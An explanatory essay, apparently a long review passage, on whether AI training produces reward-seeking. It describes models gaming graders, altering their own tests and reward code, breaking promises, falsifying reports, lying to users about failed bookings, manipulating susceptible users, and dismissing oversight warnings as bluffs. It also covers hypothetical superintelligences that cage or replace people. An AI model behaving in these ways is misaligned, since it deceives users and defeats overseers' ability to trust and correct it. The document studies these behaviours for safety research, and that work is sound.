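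Mallen thinks the model's most important omission is reflection, which he says might be the main cause of AI motivations. Systems that deliberate for long periods, keep memories and exchange ideas with other copies could change their goals after training, much as culture has changed what people want. He doubts that fitness-seeking would survive this. A desire for reward in the current episode gives a system no reason to preserve that desire for later, so even a weak long-term goal might gradually replace it. The idea of reward also becomes unclear for a system that fully controls the process that assigns it.

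Other motives could become more influential even without reflection. Some fitness-seekers might focus less on graders when they believed training was over. Mallen thinks this would be dangerous if they also had a slight desire for long-term power, but helpful if they had some genuine concern for doing good work. A system with that concern might do better safety research once it no longer expected to be scored.

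## What experiments show about models and their graders

Højmark and colleagues wanted to tell whether a model aims to please its grader or to do what people intend, so they changed what it believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. Other researchers have searched models' reasoning for thoughts about grading, or given models a chance to tamper with their own scores.

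### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change a model's belief would be to state the new claim in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. When a prompt said that a grader and users preferred different styles of code, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote in the style users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents. These documents described what graders or users preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the trained model could not simply copy the behaviour.

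Changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European Union law required a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

In the final design, the documents always set two parties against each other, and two copies of the model learned opposite versions of the conflict. If R is the share of a copy's programs that have a feature f, such as double quotation marks, the grader gap is

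$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer not-}f) - R(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. If neither belief affects the model, the gap is zero. A feature already in nearly every program has little room to become more common, so for coding styles the researchers mostly compared log odds, log(R/(1 − R)). On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 93%.

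To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The method worked less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which reduced the original model's lean towards the grader but did not remove it.

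### Four stages of o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from the run that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI used this part of the run only to improve the model's abilities. None of the checkpoints had received any safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

The experiment used 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, both directions of each conflict, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law was a control, because a coding model has little reason to care about it.

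Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever party opposed it, when results were averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later checkpoints were not just responding more strongly to everyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but weaker and less consistent on some longer ones.

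The researchers also tested honesty, since a choice of quotation marks harms nobody. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain tool, but it could finish its programming work only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

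| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty led it to mostly keep its word, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred finished work. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The checkpoints differed in a similar way in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

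Training a model to cheat also widened the gap. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with an exploitable weakness, and both learned to alter the tests that scored them. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed the grader's preference about one coding style, averaged over the three opposing parties. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

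The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of doing so would not explain why the models adopted the grader's style. Redwood Research had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the larger change. The starting figure of 33 points came from a model that OpenAI had released to the public.

### How far the measurement can be trusted

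Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations unrelated to reward-seeking for why the gap grew in later checkpoints, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise. Two of these were that later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the largest differences. Each figure comes from a single retrained copy, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, the results stayed within four to six points of one another. The five copies shared most of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more, but hardly enough to produce a gap of 78 points.

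How widely the result applies is less clear, because it comes from one training run and most of the tasks were short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small gap in another model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Because the method compares only the parties researchers choose, it would miss a stronger influence they left out, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models.

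A large grader gap also does not show that a model has a limitless desire for approval. An employee who always formats reports the way the boss likes and ignores the clients' taste would have a gap of 100 points on formatting. But the employee might do this only to keep the job, and might never think of threatening the boss for more praise. The grader gap measures which of two available options a model takes. To find out whether a model's desire for approval has a limit, researchers would have to make the model give up more to please the grader, or offer it ways to get more approval than the task could bring.

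### Following a reward hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports an experiment on the o3 run that came closer to varying the cost. A user asks for an odd or an even number, while a line of data attached to the request describes a reward for the opposite kind. The late checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. The difference did not appear when the line described a cost or a loss, so the late checkpoint was not simply obeying whatever stood out in the prompt.

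The researchers then tried to make the hint less attractive. They told the model that following it would be misaligned and that they did not want this, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed it. They also stated what share of responses they would check against the user's instructions. The model responded somewhat to this figure, but sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. When the prompt said that a person would review its reasoning, the model often decided that this was a bluff. The warnings therefore may not have made following the hint seem risky, and doing so took no effort beyond typing a different number.

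Commenters on the post disagree about what the behaviour shows. One argues that only a system that wants reward in the current episode would take such obvious bait, because a system with a secret long-term goal would avoid exposing itself. Another replies that the model risked little, because nobody had yet trained it to look well behaved and it could reasonably expect that developers would not do expensive retraining over a hint about odd numbers. On this view, nobody can currently tell whether the checkpoint wanted reward as an end or as a means.

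### Reasoning about grading in training and in use

Models that reason in words before they answer sometimes mention their graders. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya measured how often this happened during o3's training. They call it metagaming, after tabletop game players who use knowledge from outside the story. A model is metagaming if it reasons about scoring or oversight that is not part of its scenario, whether or not its guesses are correct.

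Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the task about falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

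More reasoning about graders did not always change how the model acted. In one test, the model answers a private survey about the powers it would like and then must give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training went on, the model considered more kinds of oversight and more theories about what would earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, OpenAI gave the model safety training, with mixed effects:

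- In an impossible programming task, which tests whether a model will falsely claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- In the task about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the last result, an apparent success, came from a real change of motive or from the model learning to stop writing such thoughts down.

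Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between OpenAI staff and the company's coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The samples came from different models, so the rates are not comparable. Neither includes reasoning about graders that a model does not put into words.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a search for such unspoken reasoning. Researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model as it trained on programming tasks, using a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. The tool sometimes invents things, so they compared its results with a second method of detecting the same concepts. In tasks where another model graded behaviour and could be exploited, awareness of the grader was common, grew during training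 and almost never appeared in the model's words. Most of this awareness was passive, as if the model merely noted that someone would score its work.

The researchers then weakened the model's internal representation of being graded. The clearest effects were on how the model presented its work. It became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour fell too, which suggests that the grader had been encouraging these habits. Its solutions stayed mostly the same, although the researchers did not measure this precisely. They also found that the model showed little awareness of graders in real programming sessions inside the company.

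Three months later, Anthropic reported how often Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned graders in its written reasoning during training, excluding cases where the prompt already mentioned a grader. Mentions appeared in most of the longer programming episodes when reinforcement learning began and did not become much more common afterwards. In tasks that trained alignment, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

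This pattern differs from o3's. If a model mentions graders in most long episodes from the start, reinforcement learning on those episodes cannot be the original cause. The habit must have come from earlier stages of training, perhaps through text that older models wrote. That supports Turner's more recent view that language models already have thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. The pattern also shows that more reinforcement learning does not always make a model mention its graders more often.

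### Tampering with the reward

None of these results involves a model taking control of its score. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Carson Denison and colleagues, trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then placed the model in a new setting where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

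In this experiment, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that had not gone through the series of tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner cites the experiment as support for his prediction, but he reports 8 cases of tampering in 33,000 trials, which is close to the 7 in which the model also changed the tests.

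Even the higher count supports Turner's point that tampering was rare. But the experiment measured how often a model tampers before it has been rewarded for doing so. Redwood Research's two models learned to alter their tests once doing so increased their reward.

Tampering is easier when a model grades its own work, because it only has to write down a high number. Africa and Ting had two small models grade themselves on arithmetic, writing summaries, and judging whether film reviews were positive. They measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average measured quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade was the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews.

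The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on their reward, so only about 0.37 of the inflation for summaries came from making the grade the reward. In that same version, inflation was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear. One model got about 75% of its arithmetic right while exaggerating its grades, so a model can learn a task and inflate its score at the same time.

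Africa and Ting did not test whether the models would use a new way to raise their scores, which would have helped distinguish a desire for reward from a habit of writing high numbers. They warn that a more capable model might exaggerate its grades even when they do not determine its reward, to influence whether developers trust or use it.

Records from commercial training show many attempts to cheat but few that earned a reward. Anthropic used another model as a judge to find episodes in which Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside its task materials. In a large group of programming tasks, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Unrewarded attempts were far more common. In the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending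 on the model.

Models rewarded for cheating in training can also cheat in new situations. Anthropic found that about half the environments in which Mythos 5.1 learned to operate a computer either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and the company removed them from future training. On new computer tasks designed to detect cheating, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time. Most of this behaviour is specification gaming, so it does not reveal a motive.

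### Inputs that models prefer

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran an experiment closer to the one on rats with electrodes. Its researchers studied 56 models and looked for inputs that the models would prefer to others. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers asked models to compare conversations the models had just had, as well as images and audio clips, and fitted a utility to each experience. As in the formula for reward models, a larger difference in utility makes the model more likely to prefer the experience with the higher utility. Larger and more capable models gave more consistent preferences.

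*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers next created inputs they called euphorics, which included descriptions of sunlight and fresh bread, and images that could look like random noise to a person. They made the images by adjusting pixels thousands of times to increase the model's preference for the result. When models chose repeatedly between several options, one of which delivered a euphoric, they came to pick that option most of the time. Models that had been exposed to euphorics were also more willing, when promised more of them, to carry out requests they would normally refuse.

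The models' willingness to accept such requests suggests that they would give something up for these inputs. But the researchers had designed the euphorics to win comparisons, so it is not very surprising that models kept choosing them. A euphoric also differs from an approval signal because it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of the model's work, and the models had not learned to seek it through reinforcement learning on a grader's scores. The experiment shows that researchers can construct an input that some models repeatedly choose, but it does not show that approval training makes a model want unlimited approval.

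### Turner's criteria for being wrong

Turner has stated in advance what would refute his prediction that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. Someone would have to publish a result in which a trained system meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
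- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of a system doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and does not merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

A system could meet all three criteria and still have a limited desire for reward. For example, it might press a button that raises its score and do nothing more to protect or increase it. The criteria test premise 2 of the disaster argument, that the system comes to want the approval signal, but not premise 3.

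| Result | Takes reward without the task | Comes from standard reinforcement learning | Influences the reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late o3 checkpoint that breaks promises | Not tested, because breaking the promise also finishes the task | Yes, although researchers implanted the beliefs | No |
| Late o3 checkpoint that follows reward hints | Sometimes, in one very simple task | Yes | No |
| Gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat | Not tested | Yes, on tasks that let it alter the tests | Arguably, since the tests set its reward |
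| Model that could edit its reward code | Tampered in 0.14% of trials | Partly, after tasks designed to teach gaming | Yes |
| Small models that graded themselves | Not tested | Yes, but the researchers made the grade the reward | Yes |
| Models that chose euphorics | Not tested, because euphorics are not reward | No | No |

No result meets all three conditions. The 87% rate of broken promises is above Turner's threshold, but a model that broke its promise both finished the programming task and, it believed, pleased the grader, so it never had to choose between the two. The reward hints come closest to the choice Turner describes, because following the hint meant giving the user the wrong kind of number. But that test used a single trivial task, and the model had no way to alter its score.

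The best model for a future test may be one like Redwood Research's gpt-oss-120b, which learned through reinforcement learning to change the tests that determined its reward. Researchers could have it choose between a working program that earns no reward and a high score with no program. If it reliably chose the score on many kinds of task, and its training counted as standard, Turner would have to concede.

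Turner's other prediction is that a reward optimizer, if one appeared, might be imitating stories about AI systems that chase reward. To refute this, researchers would have to reproduce the result in a model that had never read about AI, show that it survives the removal of such stereotypes, or show by analysis that reinforcement learning alone produced it. The o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b and the Claude models all learned from text that describes graders and rewards, so experiments on them cannot easily separate the effect of those stories from the effect of reinforcement learning.

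## What training on user ratings has produced so far

The o3 experiments examined how a model behaves towards whoever grades its tasks. Companies also train assistants on the reactions of ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. These users often cannot tell whether an answer is right, because they were asking about something they did not know.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using user feedback and ChatGPT's memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

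OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing the signals' weights can easily have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If ratings get 10% of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.7 points. If ratings get 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

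The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading.

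The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's later account is less definite about the cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once and had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, so this episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data.

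### Hearts, goodbyes and broken tool calls

Meta ran a cleaner comparison. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave the prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

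Hearts from users rose by about 10% when training gave them a moderate weight and by 28%, or roughly 28 more per 100,000 replies, when it gave them a heavy one. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavy one. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the reward model's training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have received one.

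The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. A habit of saying goodbye explains this better than an attempt to collect hearts, because a system trying to collect hearts from that user would have had reason to try something else.

Training on user feedback can also teach a model tricks unrelated to flattery. The software company Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept slightly more of its edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied messages. But Composer also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands instead of penalizing them. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky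 edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick with broken commands. The update formula could produce the same result without that insight. Low scores on hard tasks make Composer less likely to issue working commands on those tasks, so broken commands, which carry no penalty, become a larger share of the commands it issues.

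### Where sycophancy comes from and how common it is

If people generally preferred flattery, training on their preferences would teach models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three public collections of human judgements. In comparisons that Anthropic gathered from crowd workers, the workers preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among members of the public voting on the site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in a collection from five countries.

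Much of this preference for agreeable answers is harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Using language models as graders can add to the pressure to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained one version of a small Llama model to promote the value and another to promote its opposite. Agreement with users who needed correcting averaged 39.9% in the versions that promoted a value and 36.9% in those that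 promoted its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to show an effect, so the difference is not an estimate for commercial training.

They also tested 14 commercial and open models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. The tests did not include the newest models of late 2026, but the range suggests developers can remove most of the behaviour, at least on messages like these.

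Some sycophancy predates approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. Models fresh from pretraining already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable source. They mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user merely objected. Every version with further training gave up its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from. This includes versions that had only been trained to imitate example answers, not on preferences, so a desire for high ratings cannot be the whole explanation.

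In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that six models agreed more readily the more committed the user sounded. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. That result is easier to explain if the models were giving the user's opinion too much weight than if they were pursuing approval, though a model pursuing approval might also follow the instruction in order to please the user.

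Users' ratings can differ from what they would want on reflection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort people's beliefs, make their value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it. A company that trained only on these ratings would reward some conversations that its users later regretted.

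### Models that single out susceptible users

A model that flatters everyone may simply have a habit of agreeing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings would lead a model to treat people differently according to what they reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and supply the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the replies rated highest and away from those rated lowest.

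When every user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user could not see this. The model learned to claim success or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another setting, it learned to agree with extreme political views.

The researchers then mixed two kinds of user in a setting that resembled therapy. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to drink, steal or become violent, while other users did not. The model also received background notes, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage this behavior in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the notes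 did not mention gullibility.

None of the countermeasures worked reliably:

- Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking.
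- They ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than it had before training.

Larger models exploit susceptible users more in some settings and less in others. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings for 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when a general chatbot gave advice (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). Only a validation-seeking tone identified susceptible users in the advice setting, and larger models seem better at detecting it. Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation.

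Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn high ratings from susceptible users without harming them, for instance by asking them questions. In the therapy setting, two pretrained models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest assistants did, although assistants the same size as those two models did so very little. A model's training before it is optimized for ratings therefore affects how it earns high ratings.

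Targeting also requires some clue about what each user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong, using the Reddit community's verdicts as the standard. Each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training led the model to clear posters who were at fault 3 to 4 points more often. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it had become more lenient toward both.

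Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate at which the model cleared authors who were at fault rose by 11 points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model cleared at least 96% of the authors who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter than the original model with at-fault authors who had other goals.

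### What flattery reveals about goals

Flattery easily fits at least three of the six goals that could earn the same approval in training. A system would flatter people who reward it if it wanted a favourable verdict, had a habit of agreeing, or had a crude idea of kindness that meant making people feel good now, regardless of later effects. The GPT-4o episode can't show which of these goals the model had, because users liked the flattery and nobody gave the model a choice between pleasing them and earning a rating.

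The Reddit experiment is evidence against the idea that the model wanted the approval of the person it was talking to. A model that wanted this should be candid with someone who asks for candour. The Qwen model trained on hidden goals hardly adjusted to such requests, which looks more like a general habit. But the original model had hardly responded to them either, so it may have been too weak to use them.

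Targeting is stronger evidence that training made behaviour sensitive to the approval signal. A general habit of agreeing or being kind to everyone doesn't explain why a model would encourage one person to gamble and advise another against it when they differ mainly in whether they would reward encouragement. A narrower habit could still explain this, such as encouraging people whenever the notes describe them as dependent. To rule this out, researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to teach the model that independent users are now the ones who reward encouragement. If the model switched targets without further training on ratings, its beliefs about approval would be guiding its behaviour.

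When Williams and colleagues let the model reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even while it planned to manipulate the user. This could reflect a distorted form of kindness, or it could be a rationalisation, since the model sometimes misread the user's notes in ways that supported the advice that training had rewarded.

In the booking experiment, the model moved from lying to a subtler method because training, over many rounds, strengthened whichever replies still earned good ratings after the filter had removed the lies. This shift looks more like planning, but a system that planned to secure approval would change its method during use, as soon as the old one failed and without any update to its parameters.

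None of these models gave up anything to win approval or tried to make approval permanent, but they had little opportunity to. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' study lasted one or two replies, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. The models could not edit the ratings, choose who gave them or prevent their own retraining. With so few options, a system with a boundless desire for approval would write much the same flattering replies as one with a mild habit of flattery, so the replies barely help distinguish the two.

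Composer could take more kinds of action than any of the chatbots because it edits files and runs commands during real work. The tricks that Cursor reports exploited gaps in how the company counted feedback, without changing the feedback itself. Cursor does not say whether Composer ever had the access to change it.

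## Whether a goal of human satisfaction has a harmful maximum

A defender of the disaster argument can accept Turner's claim that reward does not become the system's goal. Even if training instead gives the system the goal of human satisfaction, the system will have learned its concept of satisfaction from examples in pretraining. The option that scores highest on that concept may be one that no example covered and that people would hate.

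### Two ways to fail at making people happy

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares describes two systems that behave alike in training, telling people jokes, buying them flowers and listening when they need to talk. Both then become far more capable.

One hypothetical AI system cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in unusual cases. Once it has the power, it locks each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and gives them large doses of opiates. A second system has a mixture of drives, such as desires for energy and memory, but doesn't care about happiness. During training, its drives happened to balance in a way that pleased people. When it gains more power, that balance is lost, and it uses most of the universe for things that involve little happiness.

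Soares argues that these failures need different remedies. To prevent the opiate cells, developers would have to make the system's concept of happiness match their own even in extreme situations, including ones that only a very powerful system could bring about. Correcting the concept would not fix the system with mixed drives, because its choices don't depend on that concept. Developers would have to get it to care about one particular thing. A system could also have both faults, and might use most of its resources to gather energy and memory and a small share to maintain drugged creatures that resemble people.

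One commenter on the essay doubts that the distinction is real, arguing that the system has the wrong goal in both cases and that whether it has one goal or many depends on how an observer describes it. A desire for happiness, for example, might consist of separate desires for laughter, calm voices and thanks. Even so, altering a system's internal estimate of people's happiness would distinguish the two, because only the opiate system would then change its plans.

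Another commenter points out that the opiate system might still do well on its training objective if that objective simply rewards happiness. The mistake would then be in the developers' choice of reward, which the system learned correctly. If human raters provided the reward, most would surely give the cells a terrible score, so the mistake would be in how the system extended its concept to a case the raters had never judged.

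In the long run, Soares would prefer a goal closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He does not recommend happiness as a goal, but he concedes that it would be easier for a system to learn, because people have written much more about happy people than about ideal futures.

### The story of Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a story about Mink, an imaginary chatbot. A company trains Mink to keep users engaged in conversation, and Mink later becomes superintelligent. The book gives four versions of what happens next.

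In the simplest version, Mink's goal is what its training rewarded. It keeps people alive because the goal requires someone to talk to, but it cages them, forces them to chat day and night, and makes them say how delighted they are. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example and don't expect reality to be so simple, but it shows that a goal can have a terrible maximum even if the system learns it without error.

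In the next version, Mink prefers synthetic partners, which the book calls a minor complication. It kills everyone and talks to AIs it has designed to be perfectly engaged and delighted. All of Mink's users in training were human, so its training didn't need to settle whether a user had to be human.

In the third version, certain odd inputs trigger Mink's engagement detector more strongly than any real conversation does, much as opioids affect people more strongly than ordinary pleasures. Mink no longer needs people or conversation, so it spends eternity having other AIs send it strings of nonsense that set off the detector.

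In the final version, Mink prefers angry partners to happy ones. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no reason for this and compare it to the peacock's tail, which nobody would have predicted from knowing that evolution favours survival and reproduction. The earlier versions exaggerated something recognisable, but here developers could not have guessed even the direction of the error. Angry partners could be synthetic too, so Mink would still have no particular reason to keep people alive.

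Mink would behave well during training in every version, because its company would otherwise correct it. It would tell the company that it wanted good conversations, and it might believe this, just as someone who has never heard of opioids can honestly say that she wants only ordinary pleasures.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say critics accuse their own AI work of endangering the world, object that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a fair criticism of Mink as a forecast. But the story also makes the logical point, which needs no evidence, that the same good behaviour in training is compatible with all four endings. The Center for AI Safety's euphorics also give some support to the version with odd inputs, although researchers searched for those inputs and the models only had to choose them.

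Mink's goal is engagement, so the story may not fully apply to a goal of satisfaction. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the book's companion website, explains why most goals would give a powerful AI no reason to keep people around. Its example is an AI whose goal is symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if only human symmetry counted, the AI would achieve more by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies using as few resources as possible than by letting the present population live freely.

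The same reasoning applies to engagement and to smiles. But the companion page makes an exception for an AI that cares about people's welfare for its own sake, and a system that wants people to be satisfied is much closer to that than Mink is. Such a system would need someone to satisfy, though not necessarily the people already alive. If it wanted as much satisfaction as possible, it could do better by breeding a population that is easily pleased and needs little food. Replacing people this way would be a failure if the system instead wanted to satisfy the present population by their own standards.

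### How a good approximation can fail

Suppose a system can tell a lonely person jokes, help with whatever is making them lonely, or keep them drugged and isolated. The table scores each option on the system's learned idea of satisfaction and on the true one, which is what people mean by satisfaction.

| Option | Learned idea | True idea |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 6 | 5 |
| Real help | 8 | 8 |
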